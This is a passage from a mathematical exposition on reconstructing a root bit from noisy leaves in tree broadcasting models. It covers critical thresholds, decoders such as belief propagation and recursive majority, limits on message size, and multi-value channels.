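Borgs and colleagues do this with a short recursion, which also works for slightly asymmetric flips. As in the leaf-count proof, let the bias m be the probability of a +1 root given the leaves, minus that of a −1 root. Let x_n be the average of m² when the leaves are at depth n. Then x_n is 1 if the leaves always determine the root's value and 0 if they never help. The average of |m|, which sets the success rate, lies between x_n and √x_n, so recovery is possible exactly when x_n does not shrink to zero as n grows.

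Two operations build a tree of depth n from trees of depth n − 1. The first adds an edge above a subtree. This multiplies m by θ, and so multiplies its mean square by θ². The second joins two subtrees at a common root. If their separate biases are u and v, Bayes' rule gives a combined bias of

(u + v)/(1 + uv).

Two pieces of evidence with a bias of 0.5 each therefore combine to 0.8, not 1. Opposing pieces cancel.

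To average this formula over all leaf patterns, Borgs and colleagues use the fact that the mean of m when the root is +1 equals the overall mean of m². They expand the fraction and bound the remainder using |m| ≤ 1. If the two pieces have mean squares y and z, the combined mean square is at most y + z − yz. Joining all b subtrees in this way gives

x_n ≤ bθ²x_{n−1} − (b − 1)θ⁴x_{n−1}².

The first term contains the growth rate from the information bound, and the second is the loss from overlapping evidence. At bθ² = 1, the first term is x_{n−1}, so each level reduces x by at least a fixed multiple of x². x cannot settle at a positive value, because every further level would subtract at least a fixed amount. It therefore falls to zero, and recovery fails at the threshold itself.

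The recursion also shows how fast the evidence fades. At bθ² = 1 it implies

x_n ≤ b²/(b² + (b − 1)n),

while the leaf-count calculation gives a lower limit of b/(b + (b − 1)n). Evidence at the threshold therefore fades in proportion to 1/n, far more slowly than the exponential decay on the side where recovery fails.

If we keep the joining rule as a product instead of simplifying it, the recursion becomes

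x_n ≤ 1 − (1 − θ²x_{n−1})^b.

This is the formula for unbroken lines with θ² in place of θ. The weak argument gave the wrong threshold because it assumed that each edge passes on a fraction θ of the evidence, but for mean squared bias the fraction is θ². Gu and colleagues derive the same formula by replacing the message from each subtree with one that is either perfectly accurate or blank, a change that can only help the observer.

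For b = 3 and ε = 0.25, where bθ² = 0.75, the two formulas give these limits on the best guess's success rate. The last column shows the success rate that the leaf count guarantees.

| Depth | Upper limit from unbroken lines (θ) | Upper limit from squared bias (θ²) | Lower limit from the leaf count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.938 | 0.880 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.911 | 0.806 | 0.650 |
| 5 | 0.887 | 0.679 | 0.547 |
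| 10 | 0.882 | 0.583 | 0.510 |
| 20 | 0.882 | 0.520 | 0.501 |

These limits apply to any decoder, so they are useful for finite trees too. At depth 5, no method of combining the 243 leaves can be right more than 68% of the time. By the same calculation, the best success rate at depth 10 is between 57% and 73% for a tree with b = 3 exactly at the threshold.

### Irregular trees at the threshold

On irregular trees, the branching number doesn't determine whether the root can be recovered at the critical noise level. Pemantle and Peres (2010), in *The Critical Ising Model on Trees, Concave Recursions and Nonlinear Capacity*, used the circuit from the weighted leaf count, with the resistance of an edge ending k steps from the root simplified to θ^{−2k}. Recovery is possible exactly when the total resistance from the root to infinity is finite. Evans and colleagues had already shown that finite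 resistance is sufficient. Pemantle and Peres proved that it is also necessary, assuming that no edges come arbitrarily close to perfect copying.

Their proof tracks the average log-odds of the root with a recursion. Each child contributes at most θ²m/(1 + κm), where m is now the child's own average log-odds and κ is a positive constant. Adding a resistor in series changes a circuit's conductance by a rule of the same form. The evidence that reaches the root is therefore at most a constant times the circuit's conductance, which is zero if the resistance is infinite.

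If all the nodes on a level have the same number of children, the total resistance is the sum of θ^{−2k}/N_k over all levels, where N_k is the number of nodes on level k. On a regular tree at the threshold, every term equals 1 and the sum is infinite. If level k instead has about k^α times as many nodes as in the regular tree, the terms become about k^{−α}, and their sum is finite only if α > 1. Widening level k by a factor of k is therefore not enough to make recovery possible at the critical noise level, but widening it by a factor of k² is.

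### Just inside the threshold

Recovery becomes possible as soon as ε falls below its critical value, but the critical value alone doesn't determine how quickly the observer's advantage then grows. Until 2020, the known bounds showed that the information in a very deep tree grows in proportion to τ, the distance below the critical value, but placed the growth of the advantage only somewhere between τ and √τ.

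The uncertainty was about how the evidence is spread over leaf patterns. Near the threshold, the gain per level in the recursion is bθ² − 1, or about 4√b · τ. The loss grows with x, and the two balance when x is proportional to τ. If a few patterns settled the root's value and the rest were useless, the average of |m| would equal x, and the advantage would be proportional to τ. If almost every pattern gave weak evidence, the average of |m| would be close to √x, and the advantage would be proportional to √τ.

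Gu and colleagues studied this question by channel comparison. At each level, they replaced the true message from a subtree with a simpler one that was provably more informative or provably less so, which gave upper and lower bounds on what the leaves reveal. For binary trees, they proved that the information is between about 8.16τ and 14.21τ bits when τ is small. A finer numerical version, which divided the possible messages into 1,024 intervals, suggested that 8.16 is the true figure, and they conjectured that the information is (4√2/ln 2)τ bits to leading order. The numerical version also gave an exponent of 0.504 for the advantage, close to the ½ of a square root, which led them to the √τ conjecture mentioned earlier.

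Both conjectures are now theorems. Yu and Polyanskiy (2021), in *Broadcasting on Trees Near Criticality: Perturbation Theory*, proved them for every branching factor and found the constants. To leading order in τ, the information in an infinitely deep tree is

2b√b/(b − 1) · τ

in natural units (divide by ln 2 for bits), and the best guess is right with probability

½ + √(2b√b/(π(b − 1))) · √τ.

For a binary tree, the success rate is about ½ + 1.34√τ. Lowering ε by 0.001 from its critical value raises the limiting success rate from 50% to about 54%, and lowering it by 0.01 raises it to about 63%. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound from the leaf count guarantees only 50.6% and 55% for the same two values of ε.

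The square root comes from the variance of the root's log-odds. These log-odds are a sum of contributions from the root's children, which are in turn sums of contributions from their own children, and so on. Near the threshold each contribution is small, and adding many of them produces a bell curve. Jain and colleagues had already proved a weaker form of this bell-curve limit. Yu and Polyanskiy showed that the variance is proportional to τ, so the typical strength of the evidence, and therefore the observer's advantage, is proportional to √τ.

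Their formulas also hold if the observer reads the leaves through independent symmetric noise, provided some signal remains. Yu and Polyanskiy (2022), in *Ising Model on Locally Tree-like Graphs*, showed that such noise leaves the limiting success rate unchanged at any flip probability where recovery is possible, not only near the threshold. Their proof uses a stronger version of the comparison with separate chains.

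As with the leaf count, the limiting values appear slowly near the threshold. A binary tree with τ = 0.001 needs nearly 180 levels before they appear. A ten-level binary tree at this noise level has lost less of the evidence, so it does better than the 54% limit. The leaf-count bound alone guarantees a success rate of at least 58%.

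## Choosing how to decode: leaf count, recursive majority or belief propagation

The threshold determines whether the leaves hold lasting evidence about the root. A natural way to combine that evidence is to send messages back up the tree, with each node computing its message from those of its children. Jain and colleagues describe three well-known decoders that work this way. In the leaf count, each node adds up its children's totals and sends the sum. In recursive majority, it sends a single bit, the value that most of its children sent. In belief propagation, it sends the probability that its own bit is +1, given all the leaves below it.

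For symmetric bit flips, belief propagation and the leaf count work at every noise level where recovery is possible. Recursive majority stops working at a lower noise level, because each node passes up a single bit, which gives the direction of the evidence but not its strength.

### Sending a probability

Belief propagation expresses each probability as a bias (the probability of +1 minus that of −1), which each edge multiplies by θ, as in the impossibility proof. A leaf's message is its own value. If a node's children send biases y₁, …, y_b, child i therefore gives a bias of θyᵢ about the parent. The leaves below that child are then more probable under a +1 parent than under a −1 parent by a factor of (1 + θyᵢ)/(1 − θyᵢ). Given the parent's bit, the leaves below different children are independent, so these factors multiply. Bayes' rule gives the parent's own bias:

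y = [Π(1 + θyᵢ) − Π(1 − θyᵢ)] / [Π(1 + θyᵢ) + Π(1 − θyᵢ)].

This update is exact because the leaves below a child carry information about the rest of the tree only through that child's bit, and the child's bias captures all of that information. At the root, the sign of y gives the more probable value of the bit, which is the best possible guess. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of nodes, whereas summing over every assignment of bits to the inner nodes would take exponential time.

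For example, in a tree with b = 3, ε = 0.1 and depth 2, the three groups of leaves might be + + +, + − − and + − −.

1. For the unanimous group, the products are 1.8³ = 5.832 and 0.2³ = 0.008, so its parent's bias is 5.824/5.840 = 0.997.
2. For each split group, they are 1.8 × 0.2² = 0.072 and 0.2 × 1.8² = 0.648, so the bias is −0.576/0.720 = −0.8.
3. At the root, they are 1.798 × 0.36² = 0.233 and 0.202 × 1.64² = 0.544, so the bias is −0.40.

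The root is therefore −1 with probability 0.70. The leaf count gives +1, because five of the nine leaves are +1, but recursive majority gives −1, because two of the three groups have a −1 majority.

The leaf count goes wrong because it doesn't limit how much a group of leaves can contribute. In log-odds, each child adds ln[(1 + θyᵢ)/(1 − θyᵢ)] to the root. This can never exceed ln[(1 − ε)/ε], which is 2.20 here, because the edge above the child may have flipped however many leaves below it agree. The unanimous group contributes 2.19, almost the maximum, and each split group contributes 1.52 in the other direction. The leaf count instead gives the unanimous group three times the weight of a split one.

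The leaf count's weighting becomes the better one as noise increases, because when the terms θyᵢ are small, the update reduces to y ≈ θΣyᵢ, a scaled total. On this nine-leaf tree, the best guess for the pattern above is −1 when ε is below 0.257 and +1 when ε is higher. The two simpler decoders disagree only on this kind of pattern, so the best guess matches recursive majority below that value and the leaf count above it. In deeper trees, belief propagation can differ from both.

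The leaf count is usually almost as accurate as belief propagation. On the nine-leaf tree at ε = 0.1, it is right 95.3% of the time, against 95.9% for belief propagation. Garnier-Brun and colleagues simulated both decoders on the same binary trees and found a small gap at all noise levels, which was largest at intermediate noise and grew with depth. In infinitely deep trees, the gap vanishes at the threshold. If we approximate the leaf count by a bell curve with the same mean and variance, its advantage over random guessing just inside the threshold has the same leading term that Yu and Polyanskiy proved for the best possible guess.

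### Sending one bit

To analyse recursive majority, let u be the correlation between a child's estimate and the child's true bit. The estimate's correlation with the parent's bit is then θu. Let f_b(v) be the correlation between a bit and the majority of b independent estimates of it, each with correlation v. At the leaves u = 1, and each level up replaces u with f_b(θu).

With three children, each estimate is right with probability p = (1 + v)/2, and the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. In terms of correlations, this is

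f_3(v) = (3v − v³)/2.

Whether an advantage survives depends on how the map treats very weak evidence. When v is close to zero, the estimates are nearly fair coins, and one child's estimate decides the majority only if the other b − 1 are tied. For odd b, adding this chance over all the children gives the slope of the map at zero:

f_b′(0) = b · C(b − 1, (b − 1)/2) / 2^{b−1},

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The curve bends downwards from there, so f_b(θu) can equal u at a positive value only if θ · f_b′(0) is above 1. Otherwise every level reduces the correlation, and it sinks to zero. The condition agrees with the exact threshold that Mossel gives for odd b.

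For b = 3, the slope is 3/2, so recursive majority needs θ above 2/3, or ε below 1/6 ≈ 0.167. Leaf count and belief propagation work up to ε ≈ 0.211.

| Branching factor b | Critical ε, leaf count and belief propagation | Critical ε, recursive majority | bθ² that recursive majority needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.211 | 0.167 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.276 | 0.233 | 1.42 |
| 9 | 0.333 | 0.297 | 1.49 |
| 25 | 0.400 | 0.376 | 1.54 |
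| 101 | 0.450 | 0.438 | 1.56 |

As b grows, the last column approaches π/2 ≈ 1.57. The critical flip probabilities get closer, but recursive majority still needs up to 57% more children to tolerate the same noise. At ε = 0.35, for instance, it needs 17 children per node, compared with 12 for the leaf count.

At ε = 0.1 and b = 3, the correlation under recursive majority settles at u = 0.884, the solution of u² = (3θ − 2)/θ³ = 0.781. This corresponds to the 94.2% success rate quoted earlier. At ε = 0.19, θ · f_3′(0) is 0.93, so each level eventually removes about 7% of the remaining correlation. The leaf count still works at this noise level because bθ² = 1.15, which is above 1.

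| Depth | Recursive majority, ε = 0.10 | Recursive majority, ε = 0.19 | Leaf count, ε = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.972 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| 2 | 0.959 | 0.845 | 0.839 |
| 5 | 0.945 | 0.740 | about 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.942 | 0.650 | about 0.72 |
| 30 | 0.942 | 0.533 | about 0.69 |
| Limit | 0.942 | 0.5 | about 0.69 |

The leaf-count figures from depth 5 on are estimates from a bell-curve approximation, which is within half a percentage point of the exact value at depth 2. Recursive majority is slightly more accurate at depth 2. The leaf count overtakes it at around depth 4, but the difference becomes large only after about ten levels.

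On a binary tree, if a node whose two children disagree tosses a coin, its estimate is no better than a single child's, and recursive majority fails at every noise level above zero. Biologists instead use a method called parsimony, which looks for the assignment of ancestral values that requires the fewest changes. In its upward pass, a node whose children disagree sends a third message, "?". When the evidence is weak, about a third of messages are "?", and each level multiplies the signal by 4θ/3. Parsimony therefore works for θ above 3/4, or ε below 0.125, which is most of the way to the critical value of 0.146. Mossel notes that for odd b, parsimony is the same as recursive majority.

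Recursive majority can also withstand an adversary who controls entire subtrees, a strength these thresholds don't capture. *How Robust are Reconstruction Thresholds for Community Detection?* (2015) proves that it still recovers the root up to some critical flip probability. Suppose the adversary controls everything below each flipped edge. For b = 3, replacing the correlation map with one in which every such subtree reports the wrong value gives a critical ε of 1/9. At ε = 0.1, recursive majority is still right at least 92.6% of the time at any depth. The leaf count fails because, on average, only 0.9ⁿ of the leaves are outside the adversary's control, which is less than half from depth 7 onwards. Recursive majority does better because a captured subtree, however large, gets only one vote at the node above it.

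### Sending a few bits

Both decoders that reach the threshold need an unbounded number of message values, because the leaf count's totals grow with the tree and belief propagation uses exact real numbers. In 2000, Evans and colleagues conjectured that for any fixed number L of message values, there is some noise level at which recovery is possible but the accuracy of every decoder restricted to L values approaches chance as the tree gets deeper. Mossel had proved a special case in 1998, for one-bit messages and a single rule that treats +1 and −1 alike.

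Jain and colleagues proved the conjecture for regular trees and measured the loss. Let ε(L) be the highest flip probability up to which some decoder with L message values keeps a lasting advantage. For each branching factor there are positive constants c and C such that

L^{−C} ≤ ε_c − ε(L) ≤ L^{−c}.

A message of m bits has L = 2^m possible values, so the loss in tolerable noise shrinks exponentially with the number of bits. The upper bound on the loss comes from rounding belief propagation's messages to L values. The lower bound holds for every rule, including rules that use randomness or change from level to level.

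Jain and colleagues show that rounding doesn't always remove a fixed share of the evidence at each level, so the lower bound can't be proved by simply treating rounding as extra noise. Suppose that messages are almost always 0 and occasionally 1, and each node sends 1 if any child did. A node rarely receives two 1s, so this rule preserves almost all the information. For one-bit messages, they proved that only rules of this type and their mirror images avoid a loss. But such rules also make 1s more common at each level, until nodes often receive two 1s and lose information.

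With more message values, there are too many possibilities to track in this way. The general proof instead tracks the bias an observer would infer from a node's message. Near the threshold these biases are small, so combining them is almost the same as adding them. A decoder that kept nearly all the evidence would therefore be adding many small independent contributions, level after level, and the distribution of its biases would approach a bell curve. But a decoder with L messages can produce only L different biases, and a distribution on L points cannot come arbitrarily close to a bell curve, so the decoder must keep losing some of the evidence. Close enough to the threshold, that loss exceeds the small gain per level, bθ² − 1, and the advantage shrinks to zero.

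The theorem doesn't give values for c and C, so we can't use it to work out how many bits a particular tree needs. For wide trees, we can make a rough estimate. If the combined evidence at a node follows a bell curve, the best one-bit summary keeps 2/π, or 64%, of the evidence's squared correlation with the node's bit, which explains why the bθ² required by recursive majority approaches π/2. The best two-bit summary keeps 88%, and the best three-bit summary keeps 97%. The required bθ² would then be about 1.57 for one bit, 1.13 for two and 1.04 for three. By this estimate, letting nodes send a coarse level of confidence with their answer closes most of the gap between recursive majority and the Kesten–Stigum threshold, bθ² = 1.

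### Where the memory limit does not apply

The theorem concerns infinitely deep trees. On a shallow tree, a one-bit decoder may be optimal, as recursive majority is in the nine-leaf example at ε = 0.1.

It also assumes that information moves strictly upwards and that the decoder reads each leaf once. Letting nodes read further down does not remove the limit. Mossel describes decoders in which each node stores one bit but takes a majority over its descendants ℓ generations below. With b = 3 and ℓ = 2, the slope condition is θ² · f_9′(0) > 1, so this decoder works up to about ε = 0.181, compared with 0.167 for ordinary recursive majority. Larger values of ℓ come closer to 0.211 but never reach it. Peres conjectured that the same would hold if each node could store any fixed number of bits. If all nodes on a level use the same rule, the conjecture follows from the memory theorem, because the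 intermediate nodes could relay everything in one longer message of fixed size.

Using each leaf more than once does help. *Parallels Between Phase Transitions and Circuit Complexity?* (2019) studies belief propagation as a circuit of simple logic gates. Jain and colleagues explain that, for a tree of depth n, a circuit whose depth is proportional to n can find the more probable root value whenever the bias exceeds 1/bⁿ. Each wire carries only one bit, but the circuit uses each leaf a number of times that grows exponentially with n, so it is no longer a tree that sends each leaf's evidence upwards once. Circuits of fixed depth built from AND and OR gates cannot usefully approximate belief propagation, even on average. If the gates can also take majorities, a fixed depth is enough once bθ² exceeds some constant greater than 1.

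Another option is to let information flow both up and down the tree. Glauber dynamics repeatedly picks an inner node at random and redraws its bit with probabilities determined by its neighbours' bits, including its parent's. Mossel points out that this procedure recovers the root whenever bθ² > 1, even though each node stores only one bit and is updated using only its neighbours' bits. It needs many rounds of updates, while the other decoders need a single pass.

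### Knowing the tree and the noise

The decoders also differ in the information they require.

| Decoder | Message | Knowledge of the tree | Knowledge of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf count | a total | none if the tree is regular | none |
| Recursive majority | one bit | which nodes share a parent | none |
| Belief propagation | a probability | the whole tree | needed for every edge |

On an irregular tree, the leaf count works better with the current-flow weights of Evans and colleagues, but you need to know the tree's shape and the noise on its edges to calculate them.

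Assuming the wrong value of ε often distorts belief propagation's stated confidence more than its answer. In the nine-leaf example, an observer who assumed ε = 0.2 when the true value was 0.1 would still guess −1, but with a probability of 54% instead of 70%. Any assumed value below 0.257 gives the same guesses on that tree. Clancy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Based Root State Reconstruction on a Tree*, proved a similar result for larger trees with different noise on each edge. If the true flip probabilities are small enough, and the estimates are within a constant factor of them, the calculated bias at the root agrees with the true bit with high probability. The result covers only low noise, so it does not apply near the threshold.

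Estimating each edge's noise from the same leaves used to infer the root can reduce how much noise the decoder tolerates. *Inferring ancestral sequences in taxon-rich phylogenies* (2010) cites the result that choosing the root value and all the edge noises together, to make the observed leaves as probable as possible, gives the same root value as parsimony. The tolerable noise on a regular binary tree then drops from 0.146 to 0.125. On a family tree whose lineages split at random, parsimony succeeds if the splitting rate λ is more than six times the mutation rate μ. A leaf count needs a ratio of only four, because the number of lineages grows like e^{λt}, while a leaf's squared correlation with the root falls like e^{−4μt}. So when the noise is unknown but uniform, counting leaves is better than fitting a separate noise value for every edge.

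### Learning the weights from examples

If neither the tree nor the noise is known, one could train a decoder on examples in which the root's bit is visible. Garnier-Brun and colleagues did this with logistic regression, which learns one weight for each leaf and guesses the root's bit from the sign of the weighted sum. With unlimited data, training gives every leaf the same weight, so the classifier becomes the leaf count. The weights are equal because swapping the two subtrees below any node leaves the problem unchanged, and a sequence of such swaps can move any leaf to any other position. A linear classifier therefore cannot reach the accuracy of belief propagation, which combines the leaves nonlinearly.

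The number of examples needed depends on the noise. Let N be the number of leaves of a deep binary tree. For ε between 0.080 and 0.146, the classifier begins to beat chance after about N^ω examples, where

ω = 1 − 2 log₂(2θ²).

The exponent falls from 1 at the recovery threshold to 0 at ε = 0.080. At ε = 0.12 it is 0.58, and a tree with 16,384 leaves requires about 600 examples. Below 0.080, the number of examples needed for some advantage no longer grows with the size of the tree.

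More data can then make the classifier worse. Once the number of examples is comparable to the number of leaves, the classifier starts to fit accidental patterns in the training data, and its error rises before falling again. A stronger penalty on large weights (regularization) reduces this peak. Anyone who knows that the tree is regular can avoid the problem by using equal weights instead of learning them.

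### How many layers to consult

So far, the observer has seen only the leaves, and extra depth could only hurt. That need not be true if every node carries its own evidence. Baranwal (2026) studied this case in *The Value of Depth in Message Passing on Sparse Graphs* to find how many layers are useful in a graph neural network, a model that combines information from neighbouring nodes. Each node has a hidden class and a noisy measurement that hints at it. Around a typical node, the graph looks like a tree with a random number of children per node, and the task is to guess the class of the top node from all measurements within ℓ steps of it.

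Baranwal analysed a linear approximation to belief propagation that adds up the measurements after weakening each according to its distance from the top. Its behaviour depends on bθ², where b is now the average number of children. If bθ² is below 1, all the layers beyond ℓ together change the error rate by at most a constant times (bθ²)^{(ℓ+1)/3}, so adding depth soon stops helping. If bθ² is above 1, each further layer multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by bθ², and the error falls towards a floor. The proved bounds are loose. Above the threshold, the upper bound on the error is informative only when bθ² exceeds 17. At the settings simulated below the threshold, the theorem guarantees only with 45 layers what two or three achieve in practice.

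In the simulations, each node had three children on average, and its own measurement gave the wrong class 27.4% of the time.

| | bθ² = 0.65 | bθ² = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Error from the node's own measurement | 27.4% | 27.4% |
| Lowest error of the simplified decoder | 22.2%, at 2 layers | 7.0%, at 4 layers |
| Its error at 6 layers | 23.7% | 7.5% |
| Error of belief propagation at 6 layers | about 21.4% | about 4.9% |

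Past a certain depth, the simplified decoder gets worse even though it receives more evidence. It adds up measurements from nodes with common ancestors as if they were independent, so it counts the same inherited errors many times. Belief propagation accounts for the shared ancestry, and its error never rises with depth. The choice of decoder here therefore determines whether extra layers help or do harm.

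Baranwal found almost no difference between trees just below the threshold and trees just above it. With bθ² at 0.95, 1.00 and 1.05, the simplified decoder's error reached a minimum of 18.5% to 19.6% after two or three layers, then rose to about 25% by the eighth. The error of belief propagation on the same trees stayed almost flat after the fourth layer.

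## Handling richer messages, lopsided errors and visible losses

So far, each message has been a single bit, and each error has been a silent flip, equally likely in either direction. Many real messages have more than two possible values. A site in a DNA sequence can hold any of four letters, and a written instruction can be misread in many ways. Errors can also be lopsided. Someone who relays a list of requirements is probably more likely to drop one than to invent one. Some losses are visible, as when a reply never arrives.

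A version of the condition bθ² > 1 still guarantees recovery in these cases, but recovery is often possible even when the condition isn't met, because the leaves can contain patterns that don't show up in a count.

### The second eigenvalue

Suppose a message can take q values. The transition matrix M lists the probability that a child has value j when its parent has value i. To find the counterpart of θ, we give each value a numerical score, chosen so that a child's average score is always the parent's score times a fixed multiplier. The possible multipliers are the eigenvalues of M. Giving every value the same score yields the eigenvalue 1, but those scores don't distinguish between values. The largest of the other eigenvalues in absolute value is the second eigenvalue, λ. For symmetric bit flips, the scores are +1 and −1, and λ = θ.

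The leaf-count proof also works with these scores in place of ±1. The average total is (bλ)ⁿ times the root's score, and the random variation stays in proportion to it when b|λ|² > 1. Mossel states that recovery is possible whenever b|λ|² > 1 for any ergodic channel (one in which repeated copying eventually mixes all the values).

In the symmetric q-value channel, the value changes with probability ε, and each of the other q − 1 values is then equally likely. Score one value +1, another −1 and the rest 0. A child of the first value has an average score of (1 − ε) − ε/(q − 1), so

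λ = 1 − εq/(q − 1).

For example, with q = 3 and ε = 0.2, λ is 0.7, and a tree with three children per node has bλ² = 1.47. As with bits, we can treat a positive λ as the probability that an edge copies the parent's value faithfully and otherwise draws a fresh value from the full set of q. λ can also be negative, which means a child is less likely than chance to match its parent.

Suppose bit flips are lopsided, so that 0 turns into 1 with probability ε₀ and 1 turns into 0 with probability ε₁. Then λ = 1 − ε₀ − ε₁, so flip probabilities of 0.01 and 0.19 give the same λ as 0.1 in each direction.

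### What a count misses

Mossel (2001) showed in *Reconstruction on Trees* that recovery is sometimes possible when bλ² is below 1, both for symmetric channels with many values and for strongly asymmetric bits. The proof uses the positions of the leaves, which a count does not include.

When λ = 0.5, two siblings with the same value share it with their parent 90% of the time if there are only two possible values, and 99.9% of the time if there are 1,000, because independent redraws rarely coincide. A match between siblings is equally good evidence in a deep tree and a shallow one. A leaf count, however, pools leaves from the whole tree. Once the leaves far outnumber the values, every value appears many times by chance, and random variation in these counts hides the small surplus of leaves with the root's value.

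If there are so many possible values that no two redraws ever coincide, any value shared by leaves in two different branches below the root must be the root's. With b = 3 and λ = 0.5, where bλ² is only 0.75, leaves in two branches share a value in at least 33% of broadcasts at any depth, whereas a random guess would almost never be right. In the limit of deep trees, the chance that an unbroken line of copies reaches the leaves is 76%, and no decoder can succeed more often than that.

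Recovery is impossible for any number of values q when b|λ| ≤ 1. Mossel proved that for any λ above 1/b, recovery is possible once q is large enough. So for very large alphabets, the natural first guess for the threshold, bλ = 1, is correct.

For intermediate q, Mossel and Peres narrowed the range with a comparison to bits. Suppose the root has one of two values, A or B, and someone reveals every node that has any other value. This can only help the observer. What remains is an ordinary bit with symmetric flips on a thinner tree, and the theorem for bits rules out recovery when

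bλ² · q/(2 + (q − 2)λ) ≤ 1.

With three children per node, the two bounds are as follows.

| Number of values q | Recovery is possible if ε is below | Recovery is impossible if ε is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.211 | 0.211 |
| 3 | 0.282 | 0.313 |
| 5 | 0.338 | 0.417 |
| 10 | 0.380 | 0.518 |
| 100 | 0.418 | 0.648 |
| Limit of large q | 0.423 | 0.667 |

Later work improved the bounds for intermediate q. As q grows, the true limit approaches the last column.

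A lopsided bit behaves similarly if one of its values is rare. Suppose 1 turns into 0 about half the time, while 0 turns into 1 only once in 2,000 copies. Then λ is about 0.5, and in the long run about one node in 1,000 has the value 1. If we see a 1 in one child of a node, the probability that the node is a 1 is about 50%, and if we see a 1 in two children, it is 99.9%.

### Recovery with λ = 0

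Recovery can even be possible when λ = 0, so that bλ² is zero for any number of children. Mossel's survey describes a family of such channels. The smallest useful one has three values:

| Parent's value | Child is 0 | Child is 1 | Child is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

After two steps, the probabilities are ½, ¼ and ¼ whatever the starting value, so a single leaf at depth 2 or more is independent of the root. But a node's children together reveal its value, because all of them are 0 if the node is 1, none are 0 if it is 2, and about half are 0 if it is 0.

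Suppose each node has 20 children, and we estimate values from the leaves upwards. We estimate a node's value as 1 if at least 18 of its children appear to be 0, as 2 if at most two do, and as 0 otherwise. If each child's estimate is wrong at most 1% of the time, a binomial calculation shows that the parent's estimate is wrong about 0.1% of the time. The errors therefore do not build up, and the rule gives the right root value more than 99.8% of the time at any depth. More generally, recovery is possible for any channel whose matrix has no two identical rows, provided b, the number of children per node, is large enough.

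Mossel and Peres built a more extreme example from secret sharing, a cryptographic method that splits a secret so that too few shares reveal nothing. Each node holds a polynomial of degree at most b. Each child evaluates its parent's polynomial at one of b + 1 fixed points, chosen at random, and uses the result as the constant term of a new random polynomial. If every node has b children, the root's grandchildren give at most b values of each child's polynomial. Those values are compatible with every possible constant term, so all the grandchildren together reveal nothing about the root. With sufficiently many more children per node, the leaves carry information about the root that does not vanish as the tree gets deeper.

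### Where the bound is exact

Borgs and colleagues proved that the threshold bλ² = 1 is also exact for slightly asymmetric bits. Their proof allows some asymmetry for every b, but the theorem does not specify how much. They report that some researchers had concluded that the threshold was exact only for symmetric bits, as these examples might suggest.

For symmetric channels with more values, the answer depends on q. Sly (2008), in *Reconstruction of Symmetric Potts Models*, proved that the bound is exact for q = 3 if b is large enough, and is never exact for q ≥ 5. Let x_n be the probability of guessing the root correctly from leaves at depth n, minus 1/q, when the observer picks each value with the probability that the leaves give it. Close to the threshold, and when x_n is small,

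x_{n+1} ≈ bλ²x_n + [b(b − 1)/2] · [q(q − 4)/(q − 1)] · λ⁴x_n².

The first term is the usual growth rate. The second is negative when q, the number of possible values, is 2 or 3, because evidence from different children partly overlaps, as in the critical recursion for bits. It is positive when q is 5 or more, so pieces of evidence reinforce each other.

As a result, when q ≥ 5 and bλ² is slightly below 1, weak evidence dies out but stronger evidence persists. With b = 3, q = 10 and bλ² = 0.98, the formula gives a tipping point of about x = 0.009. An observer who reads the leaves perfectly starts far above it, at x₀ = 0.9. Sly also showed that the gap persists as b grows, with the critical λ approaching C_q/√b for a constant C_q below 1.

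At q = 4 the second term vanishes, and the outcome depends on finer details. Mossel and colleagues proved that the bound is exact for q = 4 when b is large, and extended the result for q = 3 to trees with random numbers of children. They also found that the bound is not exact for q = 4 and negative λ on regular trees with up to 24 children per node.

| Symmetric channel | Is bλ² = 1 the exact threshold? |
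|---|---|
| 2 values | yes |
| 3 values | yes for large b; predicted for all b |
| 4 values, λ positive | yes for large b; predicted for all b |
| 4 values, λ negative | no for b up to 24; yes for sufficiently large b |
| 5 or more values | no, for any b |

The predictions come from physicists' calculations. Gu (2026), in *Exact reconstruction thresholds on hypertrees over a symmetric binary alphabet*, still lists the cases with three and four values and small b as unproved. These cases include the trees most likely to arise in practice, which have only a few children per node.

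### When the leaves are hard to read

The threshold for recovery from leaf counts is still bλ² = 1, even where the threshold for recovery in general is different, because Mossel and Peres's result on leaf counts covers any ergodic channel, not just those that carry bits.

It is also the threshold for robust recovery, which must survive strong extra noise on the leaves. Janson and Mossel (2004), in *Robust reconstruction on trees is determined by the second eigenvalue*, considered three kinds of noise: passing each leaf through further copying steps, replacing it with a random value, and deleting it. If b|λ|² > 1, some information about the root survives at any depth unless the noise destroys the readings completely. If b|λ|² < 1, some level of noise short of complete destruction is enough to make recovery impossible. (For deletion, their proof requires every change of value to have positive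 probability.)

The threshold is simpler here because strong noise makes all the evidence weak from the start. Janson and Mossel measure how far apart the leaf distributions are for different root values. Each edge multiplies this measure by at most about |λ|², and combining b weak pieces of evidence multiplies it by only slightly more than b. So the evidence dies out when b|λ|² < 1. In Sly's recursion, noisy leaves can put the observer below the tipping point.

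The three-value channel with λ = 0 illustrates this. With 20 children per node, the rule above still works if the observer misreads 1% of the leaves. But if each leaf passes through one more copying step before the observer sees it, the observer learns nothing about the root, because each reading is then two steps away from the leaf's parent and so independent of that parent.

Clues elsewhere in the tree may not make up for this sensitivity. Suppose that, in addition to the leaves, each node's value is visible with some small probability. For this setting, Gu and Polyanskiy found in *Uniqueness of BP fixed point for the Potts model* (2023) that distant leaves can still add information that the visible nodes do not provide between the true recovery threshold and the Kesten–Stigum threshold.

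Anyone relying on recovery below the Kesten–Stigum threshold therefore needs to know both how noisy the edges are and how accurately the leaves can be read.

### What simple formulas cannot compute

Below the threshold, a successful decoder also has to combine the leaves in a more complicated way than by counting them. A leaf count is a sum of terms that each depend on a single leaf. Other formulas can include terms that depend on pairs of leaves or larger groups. A formula's degree is the largest number of leaves that any of its terms depends on.

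Huang and Mossel proved that for any ergodic channel with bλ² < 1, there is a constant c > 0 such that the correlation between the root and any formula of degree up to N^c, where N is the number of leaves, shrinks exponentially as the tree deepens. Their previous result covered only degrees up to a multiple of log N. Above the threshold, a formula of degree 1 is enough.

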